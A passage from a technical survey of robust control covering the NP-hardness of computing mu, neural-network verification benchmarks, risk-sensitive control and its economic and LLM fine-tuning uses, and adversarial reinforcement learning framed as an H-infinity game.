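The critical frequency was 8 radians per second. The pilot then repeated the test with the gain from roll rate to aileron at 80 and 120 percent of normal, and the measured margin changed visibly each time. At these settings the two predictions were nearly equal at the minimum, although the unscaled one was generally below the flight data. Processing a test took less than 30 seconds, fast enough for engineers to follow the margin during a flight.

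The agreement is good evidence that the aircraft model was accurate. It is weaker evidence for scaling, because Burken did not scale the flight data. Both 0.65 and 0.72 are unscaled, so the gap between them must come from errors in the model or the measurement rather than from the conservatism that scaling removes. The best scales for the two channels were also similar in size, which left little for scaling to improve.

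## The NP-hardness of computing mu, and the bounds used instead

Mu is easy to compute for the distillation column. Its performance test has three full complex blocks, one for each valve and one for performance, and scaling gives the exact value for up to three such blocks. For larger problems scaling may not be exact, and computing mu is NP-hard in general. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting classes into a timetable. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most mathematicians believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

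### The reduction from quadratic programming

Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, proved the hardness of mu for two kinds of uncertainty. One consists only of real parameters, such as an uncertain mass or stiffness. The other mixes real parameters with complex blocks, which stand for unmodelled dynamics of unknown phase. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Take a quadratic function

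q(x) = xᵀAx + pᵀx + c

with a lower and an upper limit on each variable. Does |q(x)| reach a given value k anywhere within the limits?

The proof turns this question into one about a control loop:

1. Treat each variable as an uncertain parameter whose nominal value is the middle of its range.
2. Build a system with one input and one output whose gain is q(x). The signal passes through the parameters, then through A, then through the parameters again, which produces the products of variables in q. Each parameter therefore appears twice in Δ.
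3. Connect the output back to the input through a fictitious complex block δ, as in the performance test for the column. The loop becomes singular when δq(x) = 1.
4. Scale the parameters so that errors of size 1/k carry them exactly to the ends of their ranges. A block δ of size at most 1/k can then make the loop singular only if |q(x)| is at least k somewhere within the limits.

So mu is at least k exactly when |q(x)| reaches k. The mu problem has less than four times as many parameters as the quadratic program, so translating one into the other takes little computation. A fast algorithm for mu would therefore solve every such program quickly.

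A loading problem shows why these programs are hard. Loads of 3, 5 and 8 tonnes have to go on the two sides of a ship so that it balances. Let each xᵢ lie between −1 and 1, where the two ends stand for the two sides, and take

q(x) = c + x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − (3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃)²

with c large enough to keep q positive. The squares reward choosing a side and the last term penalises imbalance. The maximum is c + 3, at x = (1, 1, −1). If the third load weighs 9 tonnes, no arrangement balances and the maximum drops to c + 2.8. With three loads anyone can try every arrangement, but sixty loads have more than 10¹⁷.

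Computing mu does not get easier when complex blocks are added to represent the dynamics that every model of a real system leaves out. Braatz and colleagues concluded that exact methods are futile except for small problems, but that practical algorithms remain possible.

### How well a fast algorithm can approximate mu

Toker and Özbay (1998), in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation*, later proved that the problem is also NP-hard when the uncertainty is purely complex, both for analysing a given controller and for designing one.

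An approximation of mu would often be good enough, but real and complex uncertainty differ in how well mu can be approximated. For complex blocks, scaling gives an upper bound whose relative error grows at most in proportion to the size of the matrix, as Alexandre Megretski proved in 1993. Fu reports in *Approximation of Complex µ* that the bound was within 20 percent of mu in many simulations by Doyle and his colleagues. When Fu wrote, it was an open question whether a fast algorithm could keep the error below a fixed percentage for matrices of every size, and he conjectured that none can.

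For real parameters there is no guarantee at all. Fu, in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, proved in 1997 that even deciding whether mu is zero is NP-hard. He started from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₃ or not x₆ or x₈". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes the sum

y = x₃ + (1 − x₆) + x₈,

which is 1, 2 or 3 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Fu wrote a polynomial that is zero only if every x is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. He then found a matrix M for which the determinant of I − ΔM equals this polynomial, up to a constant factor, with the x's as the uncertain parameters.

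If the clauses have a solution, the smallest parameter errors that make the loop singular have size 1, so mu is 1. If they have no solution, no parameter errors make the loop singular, and mu is 0. An upper bound guaranteed to be within a factor of a million of mu would be 0 only when mu is 0, so computing it would show whether the clauses have a solution. No fast algorithm can therefore guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of mu, however large the factor, unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

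### Bounds from both sides

Engineers therefore compute an upper and a lower bound on mu. The upper bound proves that the loop tolerates every error up to some size. The lower bound comes with a particular error that destabilises the loop. If the bounds are 0.8 and 0.7, the loop tolerates every error smaller than 1.25 times the assumed size, and some error 1.43 times that size destabilises it.

For real parameters, the usual upper bound adds a second matrix G to the scaling matrix D. If the engineer can find a D and a G for which

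M\*DM + j(GM − M\*G) < β²D,

then mu is below β. Here D is positive definite, G equals its own conjugate transpose, both commute with every allowed Δ, and the inequality means that the right side minus the left is positive definite. With G = 0 this is the earlier scaling test. The G terms cancel whenever the errors are real, so they cost nothing in that case and can rule out errors that are not real. For each β the search is still convex, a type of problem called a semidefinite program. Parrilo (2019), in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, gives a blunt reason why such relaxations are central to the field. Nobody knows many other ways to certify properties of functions of many variables.

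The mass on a spring from the first section, with damping 0.1, shows what G contributes. If the true stiffness is 1 + δ, the mass is stable for every δ above −1, so the smallest destabilising error has size 1 and mu is 1. Without G, the test must cover errors of any phase. An error that lags by 90 degrees at the resonance acts as negative damping, so the test certifies only errors below 0.1. With G, the bound on mu is exactly 1, so the test certifies every error below 1.

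In this example, mu is 1 at zero frequency and 0 at every other frequency, so software that checks a grid of frequencies that omits zero would wrongly indicate that no stiffness error is dangerous. According to Seiler, the version of MATLAB's robust control software that computes mu without a frequency grid dates from 2016.

If the two bounds stay far apart, branch-and-bound can narrow the gap. The engineer divides the range of an uncertain parameter in two, re-centres the model on each half and computes both bounds again. The engineer then discards any half whose upper bound is below the best lower bound found so far, and divides the others again. For example, the test without G fails to certify the spring over the whole stiffness range from 0.1 to 1.9, but it succeeds after repeated halving has cut the range into 15 pieces, with the shortest at the soft end. The problem is still NP-hard,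 and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. If each of ten parameters needed 15 pieces, there would be about 577 billion combinations.

Lower bounds require a different search, for the smallest destabilising error. The set of destabilising errors is not convex, so an algorithm can settle on one that is far from the smallest. ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, compared all the practical algorithms for lower bounds. Most tractable upper bounds use D and G matrices, but the agency found no such consensus on lower bounds, and researchers have tried many very different approaches. It judges a method by how well it balances computing time against the gap left between the bounds, since a bound is of little help if either is too large.

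Engineers use mu even though computing it is NP-hard, because they rarely need its exact value. An upper bound below 1 shows that the design meets its robustness target, and a lower bound above 1 shows that it fails. More computation is needed only when 1 lies between the bounds. The hard cases in the proofs are also artificial, with a logic puzzle coded into the plant. Braatz and colleagues cite tests suggesting that a combination of scaling, local search and branch-and-bound approximates mu in reasonable time for typical problems. A single MATLAB command now returns the stability margin and a modelling error that destabilises the loop. The evidence is empirical, however, and the bounds could still be far apart for a new plant with many real parameters.

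### Verifying ReLU networks

Proving that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a set is also NP-hard. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z.

Fu's logic puzzles fit into such networks as well. For x between 0 and 1, the expression

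x − max(0, 2x − 1)

is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero forces a true-or-false value. Similarly, max(0, 1 − y) is zero exactly when the clause with sum y holds. One layer of such units gives a network that violates its specification only if the clauses have a solution. A benchmark of this kind, with up to 100 variables, is part of the annual competition for verification tools that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe.

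Verification tools also work from both sides, searching for violations and trying to prove that none exist. They search by following the network's gradient towards a bad input. For the proof, most use bound propagation, which is simpler than a semidefinite relaxation. When a unit's input may be positive or negative, this method bounds the unit's output between straight lines, then carries the bounds through the layers. In the expression above, the line x lies on or above max(0, 2x − 1) for every x between 0 and 1. Replacing the unit with these bounds therefore allows the expression to be zero at x = 1/2, where the exact version cannot be. Splitting the problem at x = 1/2 removes the error, since the unit is a straight line on each side. A network with 100 such units could require 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, yet four tools solved all 100 puzzles, given about 100 seconds for each. Two others found every violation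 but could not prove any of the 50 safe cases.

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, where solving means either a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit. Vibecheck, which its authors built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. The total flatters the field a little, because almost a third of the problems concern very small text classifiers. Without those, the winner's rate is 91 percent. (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 16 main benchmarks for the previous year, so the totals are not comparable.)

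| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
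| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGGNet-16 problems change only one pixel, while the transformers contain several kinds of nonlinearity besides ReLU. The benchmarks' designers also removed the easy cases from the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, so the rates on those sets measure performance on the harder problems. Progress is easier to see on a fixed problem. The collision-avoidance proofs originally took seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools now complete all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each.

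Branching accounts for much of the success. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that uses only gradient search and bound propagation, solved 46 percent of the problems. The winner also tightens its bounds with constraints called cutting planes and uses integer programming on smaller networks, so the gap between the two tools overstates what branching alone adds. Computing time is still an obstacle for wider networks. In a test of one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 percent of images for the standard network and 14.3 percent for the wider one.

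The two fields differ in how anyone can check a claim of safety. The matrices D and G are a certificate that an engineer can test without trusting the software that found them. In the competition, a tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, but a claim of safety stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list requiring checkable proofs of safety as a longer-term goal of the competition.

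## Risk-sensitive control: one parameter between average and worst case

LQG control minimises an average cost, and H-infinity control limits the harm from the worst disturbance. A single family of controllers connects the two, and the designer picks one by choosing a number, θ, that sets how heavily high-cost outcomes count. David Jacobson proposed the idea in 1973, eight years before Zames proposed H-infinity control, but nobody connected Jacobson's idea to H-infinity control until 1988.

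### The exponential cost

Let C be the total quadratic cost of one run, the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Noise makes C random, and LQG minimises its mean. Risk-sensitive control minimises

J = (2/θ) log E exp(θC/2),

where E is the average over the noise. The exponential gives expensive runs extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. For small θ, the average of the exponential is 1 + (θ/2)E[C] + (θ²/8)E[C²] + …, and taking the logarithm leaves

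J ≈ E[C] + (θ/4) Var[C].

A positive θ therefore penalises variability, and θ = 0 gives LQG. (Some authors, including Whittle, use the opposite sign.) In finance, the same quantity is called the entropic risk measure. *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of notes based on Peter Whittle's work, gives one reason for choosing the exponential: apart from a plain average, it is the only such criterion that rises by exactly Δ when the cost of every outcome rises by Δ, so a cost that the controller cannot avoid never changes its decisions.

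Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* gives a numerical example with a chain of coupled states, where the target is the final position of the last state. Raising θ from 0 to 1.25 increases the mean cost by 4.5 percent and cuts its standard deviation by 8 percent. Raising θ to 2 increases the mean by another 15 percent but cuts the remaining standard deviation by only 2 percent.

Jacobson (1973) showed in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* that the best controller is still linear, but its gains depend on the noise covariance. The ordinary regulator's gains don't depend on it, so LQG designers can ignore the noise when they compute the feedback gain F. Whittle (1981) proved in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* that a modified separation principle still holds when sensors measure only part of the state.

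### The equivalence on a plant with one state

Take the plant from the H-infinity section, dx/dt = x + u + w, with the state measured exactly and a running cost of x² + u². Now let w be white noise of unit intensity, use the control law u = −kx with k > 1, and let J be the exponential cost per unit of time over a long run. Suppose the cost still to come from state x is px² plus a constant that grows steadily with the time remaining. Balancing the terms in x² over a short interval gives

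θp² − 2(k − 1)p + 1 + k² = 0.

Here 1 + k² is the running cost, the middle term is the decay of the state, and θp² is the extra weight that the exponential puts on noise. The constant grows at rate p, so J = p, and the relevant root is

J = [k − 1 − √((k − 1)² − θ(1 + k²))] / θ.

As θ shrinks to zero, this becomes the ordinary average cost, (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)). For larger θ, the square root is real only if the loop's worst-case amplification, √(1 + k²)/(k − 1), is at most 1/√θ. The average over random noise is therefore infinite for any controller whose worst-case amplification exceeds that limit. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) sets out the same condition for general linear systems.

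To find the best gain, differentiate the quadratic with respect to k and set the derivative of p to zero. This gives k = p, and substituting it back gives

2k + 1 − (1 − θ)k² = 0,

which is the H-infinity Riccati equation for this plant with θ = 1/γ². The table adds the average cost to the worst-case figures:

| θ | Bound γ = 1/√θ | Feedback gain k | Average cost | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
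| 0 | infinite | 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.10 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| 0.44 | 1.5 | 4.05 | 2.85 | 1.37 |
| 0.79 | 1.125 | 10 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 102 | 51.5 | 1.01 |

Moving from LQG (θ = 0) to θ = 0.25 raises the average cost by less than 5 percent and lowers the worst-case amplification by 16 percent. At a gain of 10 the average cost has more than doubled, and beyond that point it rises steeply while the amplification barely falls.

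Many controllers satisfy a given H-infinity bound, so the equivalence has to specify which one risk-sensitive control selects. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, proved that it selects the one that maximises an entropy integral. For a single disturbance, with T the transfer function from w to the pair (x, u), maximising the entropy means minimising

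J = −(1/2πθ) ∫ ln(1 − θ|T(jω)|²) dω

over all frequencies, and for the plant above this integral equals the formula for J. When θ is small, the logarithm is close to −θ|T|², and J becomes the squared H2 norm. As θ grows, the frequencies with the largest response count for more and more, until θ|T|² reaches 1 at the peak. The controller is not the one with the smallest possible H-infinity norm, because a higher gain would lower the peak further.

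The finiteness condition is a hazard for learning algorithms because J can jump from a modest value to infinity. With θ = 0.25, J has its minimum of 3.10 at k = 3.10, rises to only 4.86 at k = 2.22, and is infinite for any smaller gain. The ordinary average cost instead grows without limit as k approaches the edge of stability at 1. A reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the gain by trial could therefore step to a gain where J is infinite, even if every earlier step lowered J. Zhang and colleagues proved that two of the methods they studied, natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, keep J finite without an explicit constraint.

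### Relative entropy and the breakdown

The exponential cost has a second reading in which θ measures distrust of the model. Let P be the designer's probability model and Q any alternative. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) is the average under Q of log(Q/P), and it measures how strongly data generated by Q would count against P. Then

(2/θ) log E_P exp(θC/2) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − (2/θ) D(Q‖P) }.

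The proof starts by rewriting the average under P as an average under Q, which gives log E_P exp(θC/2) = log E_Q[exp(θC/2)·P/Q]. By Jensen's inequality this is at least E_Q[θC/2] − D(Q‖P), with equality when Q is P reweighted in proportion to exp(θC/2). So a designer who minimises the exponential cost is minimising the expected cost under the worst probability model, with models penalised more the further they are from P. A small θ makes the penalty heavy and keeps Q close to P.

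For white noise of unit intensity, an alternative model can add a drift h to the noise, which adds h²/2 of relative entropy per unit of time. The penalty is then h²/θ, or γ²h², the same term that H-infinity control subtracts for the disturbance's energy. In the example with θ = 0.25, the worst drift is 0.77x, so the worst-case plant diverges 77 percent faster than the nominal one. In that plant, the risk-sensitive controller has an average cost of 4.0 and the LQG controller has 5.3. In the nominal plant, the risk-sensitive controller's average cost is 2.53 and the LQG controller's is 2.41.

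At θ = 1 the long-run exponential cost of this plant is infinite for every controller, linear or not. In the model where the noise has drift −u, the noise cancels whatever the controller does. The penalty for this drift is u²/θ, which at θ = 1 offsets the control cost u² exactly. This leaves the average of x² for an unstable plant without control, which grows without limit. Whittle called this point neurotic breakdown, because the fear of bad outcomes overrides everything the designer knows about the noise. The same argument holds for θ above 1, where the penalty is smaller.

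In probabilistic terms, the breakdown comes from the tails of the cost distribution. In a one-step problem with final cost Sw² and Gaussian noise w of variance Σ, the weight exp(θSw²/2) grows with |w| while the probability density shrinks like exp(−w²/2Σ). Once θ exceeds 1/(SΣ), the weight grows faster than the density shrinks, so rarer outcomes contribute more and more to the average. The breakdown does not occur when the cost itself is normally distributed, because its exponential cost is exactly the mean plus θ/4 times the variance.

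### Hansen and Sargent's use in economics

Economists have used the same formula to describe preferences. In the models that Lars Hansen, Thomas Sargent and Thomas Tallarini studied in 1999, a household chooses between consuming and saving, and an exponential adjustment replaces the plain expectation of future utility. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces this operator to Jacobson and Whittle and credits the 1999 work with reinterpreting it as a preference for robustness. Under that interpretation, the household has ordinary tastes but saves as a precaution because it suspects that its model of future income is wrong.

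The two readings predict identical behaviour, so observed choices cannot distinguish dislike of risk from distrust of the model. Economists also cannot estimate the parameter from data on consumption and investment, because the 1999 analysis showed that a stronger preference for robustness changes both in the same way as greater patience does. They can estimate it from asset prices, because the worst-case model raises the premium that investors demand for holding risky assets.

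### Tail risk in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses, and training raises the average score, but a good average can hide a few very bad responses. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies risk measures, a class that includes the entropic one, to the model's drift from its starting point rather than to the score. At every token, it replaces the average drift with a risk-adjusted value.

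Other work uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR also has a dual reading: it is the mean under the worst reweighting that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. Because the reweighting has a hard limit, CVaR does not break down as the exponential cost does, provided that the mean is finite. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate model for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes α as an input, so that users can adjust it afterwards. Their main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model, on three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, writing positive film reviews and avoiding toxic text. Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the test used values in between. Higher scores are better:

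| Task | Scored on | Trained only at α = 0.1 | Trained only at α = 0.9 | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| | worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Film reviews | worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| | worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Toxic text | worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| | worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

The adjustable model comes close to models trained specifically for each α, with about 1 percent more parameters. The results are weaker evidence about the downside of caution. The cautious model did worse only on the film reviews, by 0.10 on the worst 80 percent, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.25 across five training runs. On the other two tasks, it did better even on this nearly average measure. A model trained for that measure should do best on it, so this result probably reflects imperfect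 training. None of the scores measures helpfulness, which over-cautious training would be expected to reduce.

### Choosing the parameter

θ sets how cautious the controller is, but its value means little on its own. For the one-state plant, doubling the noise intensity changes the best gain exactly as doubling θ would, and so does halving the unit of cost. A value of 0.25 that suits one machine therefore has no particular meaning for another. The table also does not show where to stop increasing θ. Almost any engineer would accept the first step from LQG, but whether to accept a cost of 5.61 for an amplification of 1.12 depends on how likely large model errors are and how much harm they would do.

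The link with H-infinity control lets an engineer choose θ from a bound on the model error. By the small-gain theorem, the risk-sensitive controller tolerates every stable model error of size up to √θ, so a bound of 0.5 gives θ = 0.25. The uncertainty set then determines how cautious the controller is, and the designer still has to justify that set.

Liu and colleagues likewise concede that they found no generally accepted procedure for choosing α in any field that uses CVaR. Regulation sometimes fixes the value. Otherwise analysts try several, such as values from 0.1 down to 0.01 in energy planning.

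Hansen and Sargent's later work offers the best-grounded method for choosing θ, which is to set it so that the worst-case model is hard to distinguish from the nominal one using the available data. For the plant with θ = 0.25, the relative entropy between the two models grows by 0.11 per unit of time. If the worst-case model were true, ten time units of data would typically favour it by odds of about 3 to 1, and forty by about 90 to 1. An engineer with only ten units of data could reasonably guard against that model, while one with forty units and no sign of the faster divergence could lower θ. This method bases the degree of caution on evidence, but the engineer still has to decide what odds are convincing. Past data also cannot rule out a change in the plant after the controller is installed.

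## The H-infinity game and adversarial training in reinforcement learning

Control theorists often describe H-infinity design as a contest. One player, the controller, picks u, and an imagined adversary picks the disturbance w. For the one-state plant, the controller tries to make

J = ∫ (x² + u² − γ²w²) dt

small, and the adversary tries to make it large. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The last term charges the adversary for the energy it uses. Without that charge a bigger disturbance would always pay, and the contest would have no solution. In his 1996 history, Doyle credits papers by Khargonekar, Petersen and others from around 1990 with connecting H-infinity control to games of this kind. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, open a textbook that develops the theory through such games.

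Researchers in reinforcement learning later borrowed the idea and trained a second program to play the adversary.

### The saddle point

Take dx/dt = x + u + w again, with γ = 2 and a starting state x₀. Integrating the identity that proved the H-infinity bound gives, for any u and w that return the state to zero,

J = 3.10x₀² + ∫ (u + 3.10x)² dt − 4 ∫ (w − 0.77x)² dt.

If the controller plays u = −3.10x, the first integral vanishes and no disturbance can push J above 3.10x₀². If the adversary plays w = 0.77x, the second integral vanishes and no controller that returns the state to zero can get J below 3.10x₀². These two strategies form a saddle point, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

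The worst disturbance is therefore a feedback law. With both players at the saddle point, the state obeys dx/dt = (1 − 3.10 + 0.77)x = −1.32x, so the loop remains stable. Without the disturbance, the state would return to zero at a rate of 2.10. The adversary slows the recovery but doesn't prevent it, because the added energy penalty for a stronger push would exceed what the push would add to J.

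For this plant, a saddle point exists whenever γ is above 1, which is also when the Riccati equation has a positive solution. In general, as Tedrake explains, if γ is too small, the adversary benefits from disturbances large enough to stop the loop from converging.

The condition that the state returns to zero is easy to overlook. Suppose the adversary sticks to w = 0.77x and the controller does nothing. The running cost is then x² − 2.40x² = −1.40x², and since x grows without limit, J falls without limit. The controller's score keeps improving while the plant's state diverges. An engineer would reject that solution, but an algorithm that only minimises J may arrive at it.

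### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its control policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Most training for robots takes place in a simulator, and a policy that works there can fail on a machine whose masses or friction differ from the simulated ones.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning. Its algorithms learned the best control and the worst disturbance together. On a linear task, the result matched the solution from H-infinity theory. On the nonlinear task of swinging up a pendulum, the learned controller coped with changes in weight and friction that a standard reinforcement-learning controller could not handle.

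Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks. They started from the view that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Friction higher than the simulator assumes, for example, is equivalent to a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. A second network, the adversary, applies forces to the simulated robot, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Training proceeds as follows:

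1. Start both networks with random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary, run the simulator and update the agent for a set number of rounds to raise its reward.
3. Freeze the agent and update the adversary for a set number of rounds to lower that reward.
4. Return to step 2 until neither changes much.

This game does not penalize the adversary for the energy it uses. Instead, the researcher decides where the forces act and caps their size. The cap is important because, as Pinto and colleagues warn, very large forces make learning unstable and a strong enough adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task.

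They tested the method on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The baseline was the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization, without an adversary. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starts. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method, tested with no disturbance:

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | With adversary |
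|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | middle of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer (three links) | middle of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best policies from the two methods differed by at most 8 percent, and the baseline was slightly ahead on two tasks. Across all 50 policies, adversarial training did better on average on the four harder tasks, which suggests that it mainly made training more reliable. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the robot's mass or the friction changed at test time.

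The adversary found some sensible attacks. For example, when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further and risked running out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues showed that preparing for an adversary was better than no preparation, but their tests were limited. Although they trained a fresh adversary against each finished policy, it was similar to the adversaries the policy had trained against. They also did not compare their method with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's masses, friction and other parameters during training.

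### How alternating updates destabilise a linear loop

Does the alternating scheme find the saddle point when one is known to exist? Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on linear plants with quadratic costs, where theory supplies the right answer. They used exact gradients, so noisy data could not be blamed for a failure. One of their plants is

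x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t),

with cost x² + u² − 2.07w² per step. The players use u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The loop is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. At the saddle point K is −5.50, L is 0.88 and the factor is 0.36.

In the first test, training began at K = −4.6 and L = 0, where the factor was 0.63, well within the stable range. With K frozen, the adversary's updates steadily raised L, and the loop becomes unstable once L passes 2.47. The adversary has no best response because J grows without limit as the loop approaches instability. Reducing the learning rate to 10⁻¹⁰ only delayed the same outcome.

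The second test began at K = −6.6, where the adversary does have a best response, L = −2.56. The adversary's updates found it, and the factor became −0.65. The adversary was then frozen while the controller updated. The adversary's energy penalty was 13.6x² per step, against a state cost of only x², so the controller could lower J by letting the state grow, which is the loophole described above. Its updates weakened the feedback towards K = −2.92, where the factor reaches 1 and the loop is no longer stable.

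The one-state plant has the same two failures, and the thresholds can be worked out by hand. Suppose that each player in turn moves all the way to its best response, with γ = 2 and the controller using u = −kx:

| Starting gain k | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2.22 | The loop is stable, but the adversary has no best response and drives it unstable |
| 2.22 to 7.5 | The gain converges to 3.10, the saddle point |
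| above 7.5 | The adversary's reply is so strong that the controller weakens its feedback until the loop is unstable |

Training that starts from a robust controller can fail as badly as training that starts from a weak one. A gain of 10, for example, is very robust, with a worst-case amplification of 1.12, and the adversary's best reply to it is w = 1.53x. Against that fixed disturbance, J falls continuously as the controller lowers its gain to 2.53, where the loop loses stability.

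### A starting condition and an update order that work

The repair by Zhang and colleagues has two parts. First, the initial controller must stabilise the undisturbed plant and keep its worst-case amplification below the bound γ. In the example above, this requires a gain over 2.22. The condition ensures that the adversary has a best response that leaves the loop stable. In the plant Zhang and colleagues use, scaled so that the limit is 1, the amplification is 1.33 at K = −4.6 and 0.95 at K = −6.6, so only the second gain meets the limit.

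Second, the algorithm must recompute the adversary's best response from scratch after every small step by the controller, so that the controller never gets far enough against an outdated adversary to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues proved that this double-loop scheme converges to the saddle point and that every intermediate controller keeps the amplification below the bound.

If the first controller fails the test, an engineer can reduce its H-infinity norm by changing its gains slightly, checking whether the norm falls, and repeating until it is below the limit. Zhang and colleagues did this starting from K = −4.6, and then even the simplest alternation, one step for each player, converged quickly. Most of their successful runs with simpler schemes began from a controller that passed the test. Some runs with several adversary steps per round failed despite such a start, so passing the test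 is not enough for every update order.

The double-loop proof builds on earlier work by the same researchers on policy gradients, methods that improve a controller by following the slope of its cost. A step that lowers the cost can still take the controller outside the H-infinity bound, because the risk-sensitive cost stays finite at the edge of the set of controllers that meet the bound. Pushing the controller back inside after each step is also impractical, because the bound is a condition on the frequency response and the set of gains that satisfy it is not convex.

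The natural policy gradient stays inside on its own. It divides the gradient by the average squared state (a matrix when there are several states). For the one-state plant, let px₀² be the cost that the adversary can force on a gain k. A natural-gradient step moves k part of the way towards p, or all the way at the largest permitted step size. No controller can guarantee a cost below 3.10x₀², so p is at least 3.10. Since the new gain lies between k and p, it stays above 2.22 if k was above 2.22. Starting from a gain of 10, full steps give 6.13, 4.19, 3.35, 3.12 and 3.10. The alternating scheme lost stability from the same start.

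Zhang and colleagues also showed that the method reaches the global optimum for plants with many states. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) extends the method to controllers learned from sampled trajectories, without a model of the plant.

None of these proofs covers neural-network policies on nonlinear plants, where the same trouble appears in practice. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. If the adversary improves faster, it can disrupt training and even leave the policy less robust, so they add a stability constraint. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should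 decrease as the system recovers, together with the policy. On a simulated cart and pole, the resulting policy recovered from impulses of four to six times the maximum control input, while the baselines almost always failed. The method is meant to guarantee robust stability, but a learned Lyapunov function certifies stability only if its inequality holds at every state in the region claimed, so satisfying it at the states visited in training is weaker evidence.

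### Adversaries compared with random forces and random masses

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) includes the comparison with domain randomisation that the 2017 work left out. Lee and Lee trained policies to balance a single and a double pendulum on a cart, using the same basic learning algorithm and 20 random seeds for every method. The baselines included plain training, randomised link masses, a random sideways force at every step, and the alternating adversary of Pinto and colleagues.

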